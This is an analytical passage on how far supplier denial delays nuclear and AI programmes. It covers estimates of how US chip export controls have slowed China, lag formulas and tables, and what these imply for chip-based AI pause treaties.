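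Delaying a programme gives its government more time to abandon it, and this effect can matter more than the delay itself. Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning its programme because of a new leader, a budget crisis or an offer from an ally. A ten-year programme then has a 40 per cent chance of ending before it succeeds. If a supplier's refusal stretches it to thirteen years, the chance rises to 49 per cent. The share of such programmes that produce a bomb falls from about 60 per cent to 51 per cent, so the refusal stops about one in seven of those that would otherwise have succeeded. A study of finished programmes would record only the three-year delay. This estimate also excludes governments that are deterred from starting a programme at all.

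A political pause can also turn a short technical delay into a long one. A hypothetical programme would produce a bomb in 1985 with free supply, but a supplier refuses a component that engineers need two years to replace, which moves the date to 1987. In 1986 a newly elected government suspends the work for five years, so the bomb arrives in 1992. By the definition of delay, the refusal caused all seven years, since the bomb would otherwise have existed before the election. If the election had come in 1988, the same refusal would have caused a delay of only two years. The seven-year figure is therefore correct for that country but does not help predict how long the same refusal would delay a programme elsewhere.

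Leaders also wait when no supplier is stopping them. Volpe (2015) points out in *Proliferation Persuasion* that most states able to produce bomb material over the past five decades have delayed building weapons or forgone them. Pakistan had a bomb in 1987 by Jo and Gartzke's dates, but first tested one in May 1998, within weeks of Indian tests. An analyst who used the test as the milestone would add eleven years to the programme, and export controls could explain few of them.

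Sometimes a cutoff strengthens political support for a programme. The Soviet refusal angered China's leaders, who named the bomb project 596 after the year and month of the letter, and Shen and Xia think it may have strengthened Mao's determination. The government gave the project priority over other industries and fed the project's workers better than most people during the famine. If the lack of equipment delayed China by three years and the greater effort recovered two, the records would show a delay of one year. They would show the same delay if the lack of equipment had set China back only one year and the leaders' attitude had not changed.

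The date of the test alone isn't enough to tell whether missing parts or a political decision delayed the programme. Minutes and engineering logs might settle this if they recorded when the engineers were waiting for parts and when they were waiting for a decision. Even then, some periods would fit both descriptions. For example, a ministry might halt a reactor both because its supplier has gone and because it wants the workers elsewhere.

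## Estimates of how far chip controls have slowed China

The American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are a supplier denial still in progress. China's AI effort has no agreed finishing point, so analysts can't compare a planned date with an actual one, as they can for China's first bomb. Instead, they estimate how far China is behind the United States in the chips its factories can make, in total computing power or in the quality of its AI models. These estimates range from a few months to several years.

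### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a gradual expansion of controls since then "in fits and starts". Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but by late 2025 the H20 also needed an export licence.

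President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a 2024 chip with almost six times the H20's processing power. Under the rule that followed in January, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), officials would consider each application separately, and exports could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Estimates of how many chips this allowed range from about one million, in the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), to as many as two million, in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

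Few of these H200s reached the Chinese mainland. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That month Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly sales to China of licensed chips of this generation, and said it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

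Washington also restricted rented computing. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in other countries' data centres, and the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies.

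The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny compared with the number in a leading American data centre, but still useful. In a little over four months, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips could do as much computation as the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024.

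As of December 2026, American law still allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China, but Nvidia is not selling any, and Chinese companies are losing access to the chips they rent. Anyone estimating the delay caused by the controls has to specify which version they mean, because the US has both tightened and loosened them since 2022.

### Chips from Chinese factories

The longest lags are in hardware. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, does not plan to produce one that matches Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024, so Huawei would be at least three and a half years behind even if it kept to its plan.

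A comparison of single chips makes the gap look smaller. In December 2025, the H200 had about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory). Huawei's customers could partly compensate by using more chips, although the institute describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

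China's greater difficulty is making enough chips. The institute estimated that China would produce between 1 and 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States and its suppliers in 2025, and 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Chinese production was rising quickly, and the institute cites a forecast that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, would make about 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the beginning. But American companies were increasing their supply even faster. Epoch AI considers the controls on chipmaking machines a major obstacle because they make it more expensive for China to produce chips in very large numbers.

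The three and a half years is a lag. To turn it into a delay, the institute would have to estimate how far behind Huawei would be without the controls, which it does not do. Nvidia was ahead of Huawei before the controls, so some of the gap would exist anyway. The delay also depends on whether the milestone is a chip that Huawei designs or one that is also made in China. If Huawei could have its designs made by TSMC in Taiwan, as it did until 2020, it would probably match the H200 much sooner, possibly years sooner. But China would then have less reason to build advanced factories of its own, so a Chinese-made chip of that quality might arrive later than it will under the controls.

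### From a compute ratio to years

Compute is the only measure for which analysts have estimated outcomes both with and without chip exports. The Institute for Progress calculated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, it would get only 1.3 to 4.0 times as much, depending mainly on how many chips China bought.

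The higher figure of 49 assumes that American companies fully exploit a feature of Nvidia's newest chips, which can calculate faster by storing each number in four bits instead of eight. On that assumption, the ratio with unlimited sales is between 6.7 and 2.1. (The institute's summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2 for both assumptions together.)

A ratio can be converted into time if the leader's compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose it multiplies by g every year. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute has what the leader had L years ago, where g multiplied by itself L times equals R. Taking logarithms gives

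lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

The Institute for Progress estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold shortfall in compute represents a lag of ln 10 / ln 5, or 1.4 years. If growth were 2.5-fold a year, the same shortfall would represent a lag of 2.5 years, because the leader would have taken longer to increase its compute tenfold.

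| Compute ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Lag at fivefold growth | Lag at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Unlimited H200 sales, large Chinese purchases | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |
| 4.0 | Unlimited H200 sales, small Chinese purchases | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | A round figure for the ratio today | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 21 | No exports or smuggling | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
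| 49 | The same, with four-bit calculation | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |

These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute. They predict how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's did. A follower whose compute is a tenth of the leader's and grows 2.5-fold a year will take about 2.5 years to reach that level, however fast the leader grew.

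The difference between two lags is much closer to a delay than either lag alone. At fivefold growth, moving from small H200 purchases to no exports increases the lag by one year, from 0.9 to 1.9 years. Moving from large purchases to no exports adds 1.7 years. With four-bit calculation, the two increases are 1.2 and 2.0 years. Refusing to sell H200s would therefore set back China's compute growth by roughly one to two years. At 2.5-fold growth, the range is 1.8 to 3.4 years.

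This is the best delay estimate for the chip controls, because its counterfactual is explicit. It is probably too high, because the ratios cover only chips made in 2026, and Chinese companies also have older ones. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 and 12, well below 21. The no-exports case also leaves out smuggling, although the institute assumes some in the cases with H200 sales.

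Another problem is that selling chips to China can slow the leader, the United States. A 2026 Institute for Progress analysis found that new H200s compete with more advanced American chips for scarce memory and factory capacity. When memory is the limit, each H200 made for China deprives American customers of 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains.

In a hypothetical case, the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 5. A sale gives China 10 more units and leaves the United States with 17 fewer. China's compute triples, which would take about eight months at fivefold annual growth. But the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 20 to about 5.5, which the formula converts into almost ten months. The extra time comes from the American loss, which does not help China reach any given level of compute sooner.

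China's government also has to let the chips in. By the institute's 2026 estimate, a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power that Chinese factories could produce that year, so the 600,000 held in Hong Kong would provide about 2.4 times that output. American officials had licensed exports of these chips, but Beijing was keeping them out. Attributing all of China's shortage in 2026 to supplier denial would therefore include chips that suppliers had already agreed to sell. Earlier denials may still have contributed indirectly, if Beijing refused the chips for fear of another American cutoff.

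### Models a few months behind

Lags in model quality are much shorter. On Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that the strongest open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Anyone can download open-weight models, which include most of the best Chinese ones.

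Even with the scores fixed, the number of months depends on how the analyst counts. Qwen3, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.3 on Epoch's index in July 2025, a little over three months after the American model o3 passed that score in April. A lag grows every day until the follower releases a better model. Chinese models listed for September, November and December scored about the same as Qwen3, so on those scores the lag had grown to eight and a half months by the end of the year.

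The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the lag when none of the leader's models exactly matches the follower's score. Dating the lag from the leader's model just above that score makes it too short, and dating it from the one just below makes it too long. The blogger prefers the third way, which is to fit a smooth line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines. The choice of method can change the estimate a good deal. In Epoch AI's comparison, open-weight models were four months behind on average and eight points behind on the index. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months.

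The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyberattack tasks. On a test of how far a model can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76 per cent and Kimi K3 averaged 32. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models.

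China is almost level on some other measures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found a gap of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4. A small percentage gap can still represent many months of development if both models are close to the maximum score, where further progress is hard to see. The gap was wider on a different index by late November, when the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

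Rankings also change from month to month. Kimi K3 was third in the world on that index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Some commentators wrote in July that China had caught up, and others wrote in November that it was falling back, partly because of when new models were released.

None of these figures measures how long the controls have delayed China, because none is compared with an estimate of China's progress without them. The lag has narrowed since early 2025, but this does not show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed further without them.

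The loss of rented chips may be a better test. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate that open models were three to six months behind and reports that the gap could now grow to nine. The crackdown on rentals is only one possible cause of the extra three to six months. American developers were also making their models harder to copy, and had just released some much stronger ones.

### Why years of hardware become months of performance

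If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 2.6. The actual ratio is several times larger, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways.

The hardware lag describes chips made in China, but Chinese developers mostly use foreign ones. Epoch AI finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. They have chips bought before each ban, weaker chips that Nvidia could sell legally, rented capacity abroad and smuggled hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that recent generations of chips have remained in use for training leading models for about four years. A ban on new sales therefore has only part of its effect in the first year or two, and a lag measured then will understate the eventual delay.

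Chinese developers can also learn from existing models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation. Chinese developers can also read published research to see which approaches have worked.

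The ratio of compute between two training runs is a poor guide to the time between the two models, because developers use compute with very different efficiency. Epoch estimates that Moonshot AI used about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its more speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released that July, is 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as much. The formula would convert that ratio into a lag of three years. Yet Kimi scored only 2.4 points below Grok, and an American model had first passed Kimi's score less than seven months before Kimi appeared.

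National compute totals have a similar weakness, because most compute does not go into training the best model. Serving users was expected to take up to two-thirds of it in 2026. A country with a tenth of the chips can still produce good models by devoting a larger share of them to a few training runs, but it will serve fewer customers and try fewer ideas. Denial may therefore hold China back a great deal in ways that a comparison of its best models would not show.

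Some of China's lag has causes other than chips. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* treats advanced chips and memory as the main limit on China's computing power, but also describes other disadvantages. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and China's specialised training data industry is at an early stage. Unlimited chips would not immediately remove these problems, but they might help with recruitment, since Qian thinks the compute shortage discourages researchers from joining Chinese companies.

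### The Soviet copies of IBM's computers

During the Cold War, people also treated a technological lag as a delay caused by export controls. IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies began producing their own compatible family, the Unified System, in the early 1970s, about seven years later. CoCom, the Western export-control group, restricted sales of advanced computers throughout this period, but the lag alone does not show how much delay the embargo caused.

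The sequence of decisions suggests that the embargo caused a shorter delay. The Soviet government did not settle on copying the IBM design until the late 1960s, several years after IBM had announced it. The embargo could have slowed the work after that decision, but it explains the earlier years only if it also delayed the decision itself. Even without an embargo, a planned economy that rewarded factories for quantity would have been slow to produce reliable electronics. A government that copies a design will also be behind the original maker, even if it can buy every part.

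Relying on distillation keeps the lag short, but it also sets a minimum. If a Chinese company needs several months to extract and reproduce the abilities of an American model, it will lag by at least that long with or without chip controls.

### Restricted and unrestricted firms

Economists can compare Chinese firms with one another instead of comparing countries. The usual method, difference-in-differences, measures how much restricted firms changed after a new control and subtracts the change at unaffected firms. This removes the effect of anything that slowed the whole industry equally, such as a recession.

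Suppose restricted firms were eight months behind the American frontier before a control and eleven months behind afterwards, while unrestricted firms went from six months behind to seven. The restricted firms lost three months and the others lost one, so the estimated delay is two months. The recent limits on rented chips could provide real numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which the rental rule does not affect. If Zhipu's releases are delayed and DeepSeek's are not, that would be some evidence that the limits cause delay.

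The comparison assumes that the control doesn't affect the unrestricted firms, which is unlikely because both groups compete for the same chips. If Zhipu responds by buying Huawei chips, DeepSeek may have to wait longer for its own. The control would then have caused the extra month at the unrestricted firms in the example, and the true delay to the restricted firms would be three months instead of two. If the unrestricted firms had instead gained customers or engineers from the restricted ones, the comparison would overstate the delay.

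Selection can also bias this estimate, because Washington tends to blacklist Chinese firms that are technically advanced or work with the military. Those firms might have grown faster than the rest without any restriction, in which case the estimate would understate the damage. The main chip controls also apply to all of China, so every Chinese developer has lost something. Comparing firms can show how much more the hardest-hit ones lost, but it cancels out the loss they all shared, along with the effect of the recession.

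Economists can also find company accounts and patent records more easily than a consistent series of model scores. A 10 per cent fall in a firm's patents or sales may be a sound measure of harm, but converting it into months of delay requires an assumption about how patents or sales affect the date of a milestone.

### Whether denial sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build the industry it lacked. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, whose chips then improve with the extra money and experience. Critics can point to models that now run on Chinese hardware. Brookings, in an article sympathetic to looser controls, notes that Zhipu's latest model, built with Huawei's chips,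 is much cheaper than comparable American ones.

The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would support its chipmakers even without export controls. Chinese regulators banned the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, reportedly to help domestic suppliers, although American companies were willing to sell them. In 2026, when the United States offered the better H200, China limited imports and kept pursuing self-sufficiency, which fits this reply. However, China had by then been under controls for three years, so its behaviour does not show what it would have done without them.

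By the institute's numbers, a million H200s would give China four times the computing power of its own 2026 production. Even if the controls were responsible for every AI chip China made that year, it would still have gained four times as much new compute by buying the H200s and making no chips of its own.

The critics could be right over a longer period. Suppose China's production in 2026 is one unit, and consider two scenarios with invented growth rates. With sales, China imports four units a year and its own production grows by half annually. Under denial, it imports nothing and its production doubles every year. China gets less new compute under denial until 2029, when it makes 8 units, compared with 7.4 from both sources under sales. Counting all the chips acquired since 2026, denial leaves it worse off until 2031. If imports rose along with American sales, as the January rule allows,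 China would take longer to become better off under denial, or never would.

The same controls would therefore delay any milestone that China could reach with the compute available before the crossover, and bring forward milestones that need more compute.

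## Applying delay figures to a chip-based pause

A coalition planning a pause would set a limit on AI capability and then need to know how long a holdout would take to reach it, starting with its current chips and knowledge. The lag between countries is a different quantity, because it measures how far a country is behind a leader that is still advancing.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how different the two can be. Gan, an economist, models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so it slows down as it catches up. If u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader halts, then with steady research

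catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With u at 3.9 the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up. Gan inferred u from those two figures, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring it. The inferred value implies that learning supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress.

The follower also needs less time to catch up as a pause goes on. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months even while both countries obey the agreement. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to reach the leader's frozen level, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. Refusing to sell chips would slow this growth in compute but would not by itself stop the follower's research.

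### The time to a fixed capability

If a holdout's hardware and methods improve at steady rates, the time it needs is

T = ln(C*/C) / ln(h × a)

C* is the effective compute needed to train a model at the limit, and C is the effective compute the holdout can put into one training run today. Effective compute is the amount of calculation adjusted for the efficiency of the training method, so a developer whose method needs a third of the calculation for the same result counts as having three times the compute. The holdout's hardware grows by a factor of h each year, and its algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a. The two gains multiply, and T is the number of years the holdout takes to get from C to C*.

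As an illustration, suppose the holdout can manage a run of 10^24 FLOP and the feared capability would take 10^26 with today's methods, a hundredfold gap. With free access to chips, its hardware grows fivefold a year. Under denial, smuggling and home production increase it by half each year, so h is 1.5. If a is 3, T rises from 1.7 to 3.1 years, a delay of 1.4 years. If a is 6, the delay is 0.7 years.

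| Yearly efficiency gain, a | T with free access (h = 5) | T under denial (h = 1.5) | Delay | T with no new chips (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 0.2 years | 1.1 years |

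Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because the holdout depends less on new hardware. The last column shows the most that refusal can achieve. With threefold progress, a holdout that never gets another chip still arrives after 4.2 years, so even a perfect refusal delays it by only 2.5 years.

That ceiling assumes the holdout's chips keep working. If a fifth of them failed each year, h would be 0.8 and T would be 5.3 years. If two-thirds failed each year, the losses would cancel the threefold gain in efficiency and the holdout would never arrive.

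The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, so it grows much more slowly than the gap itself. A gap of ten thousand doubles every figure in the table, and a gap of ten halves them. The same refusal therefore delays a state with few chips for longer than one already close to the limit.

Steady growth is also a simplification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the calculation needed by a factor of 7.2. In the example where a is 3, another jump of that size would bring the holdout's arrival under denial forward by 1.3 years, which is almost the whole delay.

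### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less compute later models needed than earlier models of similar ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by grouping models by capability and tracking those that used less compute than any earlier model in their group.

The most cited figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. In the example, this range alone means the delay could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6 years.

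*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates with similar halving times of six to eight months, but they are not measurements of the same thing. One tracks the computation used in training, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third tracks the falling price of using open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a threefold gain but also cites an estimate of sixfold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the gains from further training after a model's main training run. The estimate is probably too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data. But it measures how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls, which is the right quantity if the coalition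 sets its limit at or below today's best models. It is a poor guide to the compute needed to reach a capability that no one has yet achieved.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms, in which case a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the progress.

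All these estimates describe an industry with plenty of chips, and a holdout without them might improve more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the scale of training. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress might have cut the computation needed only 20-fold, an efficiency gain of about 35 per cent a year, compared with the 22,000-fold cut that Ho and colleagues estimated. The holdout's run in the example is a hundred million times larger, so the finding indicates that the estimates overstate the holdout's rate of progress, but not by how much.

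It is also unclear whether the pattern would persist under denial. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), if new methods pay off only at large scale, capability would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing. But researchers may have developed such methods because they expected more compute every year. If they had to work with a fixed amount, they might find methods suited to small runs.

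Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute that went into developing each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, counting innovations does not show how much each contributed, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers.

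*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example. But DeepSeek relied mainly on Nvidia chips, so the example is evidence about leaky controls rather than strict ones.

A coalition that also stopped publishing its research could slow the holdout much more. Suppose this cut *a* from 3 to 1.5. In the example, denying chips alone delays the holdout by 1.4 years, and slowing research alone delays it by 0.6 years. Doing both delays it by 4.0 years, twice the sum, because the holdout can no longer use one kind of progress to make up for the other.

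AI systems could undo this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that algorithmic progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. If a holdout already had a model able to do such work, *a* could rise even without contact with foreign researchers.

### Nuclear denial and chip denial compared

Nuclear delay figures could still help a planner who knew whether they were likely to be too high or too low for chips. The nuclear and chip cases differ in at least six ways.

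| Point of comparison | Nuclear programmes | AI chips | As a guide to chips, a nuclear figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stocks | Usually no bomb material at the start | A holdout may already own chips | Too high |
| Number of suppliers | Many for ordinary parts | Very few for the essential steps | Too low |
| Time to replace the item | Months for a centrifuge, years for a plant | Probably a decade or more without a chip industry | Too low |
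| Copying knowledge | A stolen design still needs material | A stolen model is a finished product | Too high |
| Detectability | Small centrifuge plants are hard to find | Large data centres are easy to find, small ones hard | Too low at first, too high later |
| The threshold | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as algorithms improve | Too high |

A holdout that already has chips could begin training at once. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would take about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A state that had hidden 1,000 of them could finish that run in twelve days, or one of 10^26 FLOP in 3.2 years. If it first waited a year for methods to improve threefold, the larger run would take thirteen months and finish more than a year earlier than if it had started immediately. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile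 chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to trace.

Chip denial is easier to enforce because there are few suppliers. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support it. By contrast, Britain had to approach eleven other countries when it tried to keep inverters from Pakistan.

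Chips would also take longer to replace than centrifuges. Union Carbide's small team mastered the centrifuge in fifteen months, whereas new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, according to Barnett. That timescale applies to a state starting from nothing, and much less to China. It also delays the holdout only if the holdout has to wait for new chips. With threefold algorithmic progress, a state in the example could reach the limit in 4.2 years using the chips it already has, even if it needed thirty years to build a chip factory.

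Capability is far easier to copy in AI than in nuclear weapons. A stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, but anyone who copies the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) has the model itself. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a coalition member had trained a model above the limit and a holdout stole it, the holdout would have the capability almost at once, even if it could buy only a few chips.

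Detection gives the coalition a chance to cut off a holdout's supplies or act against its data centre. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. If the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 10,000 today would need 1,000 after about two years and 100 after about four. The coalition could therefore become unable to detect the most dangerous projects while its pause was still in force.

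The falling threshold has no close nuclear equivalent. Kemp describes something similar, arguing that ordinary industry gradually became able to make centrifuges, but that took decades, and the amount of uranium a simple bomb needs did not fall in that time.

The net effect of these differences is unknown, so a planner could not, for example, multiply a three-year nuclear delay by some factor to get the delay for chips.

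### What the pause proposals assume

Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years for a pause by the United States and China alone is based on a comparison of countries' current models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The comparison measures how far countries lag while chips are still on sale. Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear how long it would take anyone to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

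They give a longer figure for a more drastic plan. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country "might" need a decade or more to rebuild. They offer no calculation for this figure. They do not recommend the plan, because they think inspectors could monitor the chips while people keep using existing AI.

In their proposal, Scher and colleagues use the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other agreements as models for inspections and export bans, but they do not borrow any nuclear delay figures. They caution that these precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they will work. Earlier plans drew on the same models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) adopted principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) conceded that more efficient algorithms might make a compute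 limit unworkable.

Algorithmic progress is the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts research. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. It also lets officials lower the compute limit immediately for up to thirty days, or longer if the United States and China agree. But a holdout would not obey either rule. Members could refuse to help the holdout's researchers but could not withdraw research that members had already published.

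The July 2026 version of the draft still describes the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today". Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP with mid-2025 algorithms in mind. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since August 2025, a training run at that limit in December 2026 would match one that used about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, slightly more than they estimate for DeepSeek-R1. They allowed for some such progress, but an improvement of 60-fold a year would have multiplied the effective limit by more than 200.

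The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to holdouts. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and the team itself attributes the setbacks to Iran's programme to repeated sabotage. The team's plan moves from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Under that plan, denying a holdout chips would only have to delay it until others could find and stop its project, which might take months. Denial is more likely to achieve this than to hold a determined state back for decades, but the plan requires governments willing to attack.

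Barnett, a critic within MIRI who helped write the draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and thinks no one can tell in advance when restraint will become infeasible. He therefore recommends acting now to track chips and keep their production concentrated.

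*Local detours on a narrow path* examines another treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, from the perspective of China's political economy and objects that the plan mostly leaves out enforcement and incentives. The objection also matters for MIRI's plan, because its supply ban depends on China continuing to refuse to supply chips to others.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would have the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's main example, an agreement of this kind remains worth keeping for only 18.9 months. By then, the follower could reach the leader's frozen level in less than seven months, and deterring it from doing so would take more monitoring than the two countries' gains from cooperating could justify. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, still well short of Plan A's five years.

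Gan's figures depend on invented values for what each country gains and loses. They also assume that overtaking a paused leader, even briefly, wins a decisive advantage. In one of Gan's own simulations, the cheating follower overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first.

### Using historical figures, or leaving them out

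One reason to use the nuclear record as a rough range is that the formula assumes a holdout makes steady progress every year, which leaves out mismanagement and loss of interest. Iran worked for nineteen years before it could run one group of centrifuges. Growth rates would not have predicted that, and an AI programme in a badly run state might go just as slowly.

The formula is also too imprecise to replace historical cases. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from under twofold to 60-fold a year, which changes the delay in the example from more than two and a half years to about ten weeks. Planners can at least test a plan against past cases. In China, France and Pakistan, losing a supplier midway may have caused no delay, so a coalition should ask what it would do if denying chips also caused no delay. Only the upper estimates for India's rocket engine would support a plan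 that needs ten years of delay.

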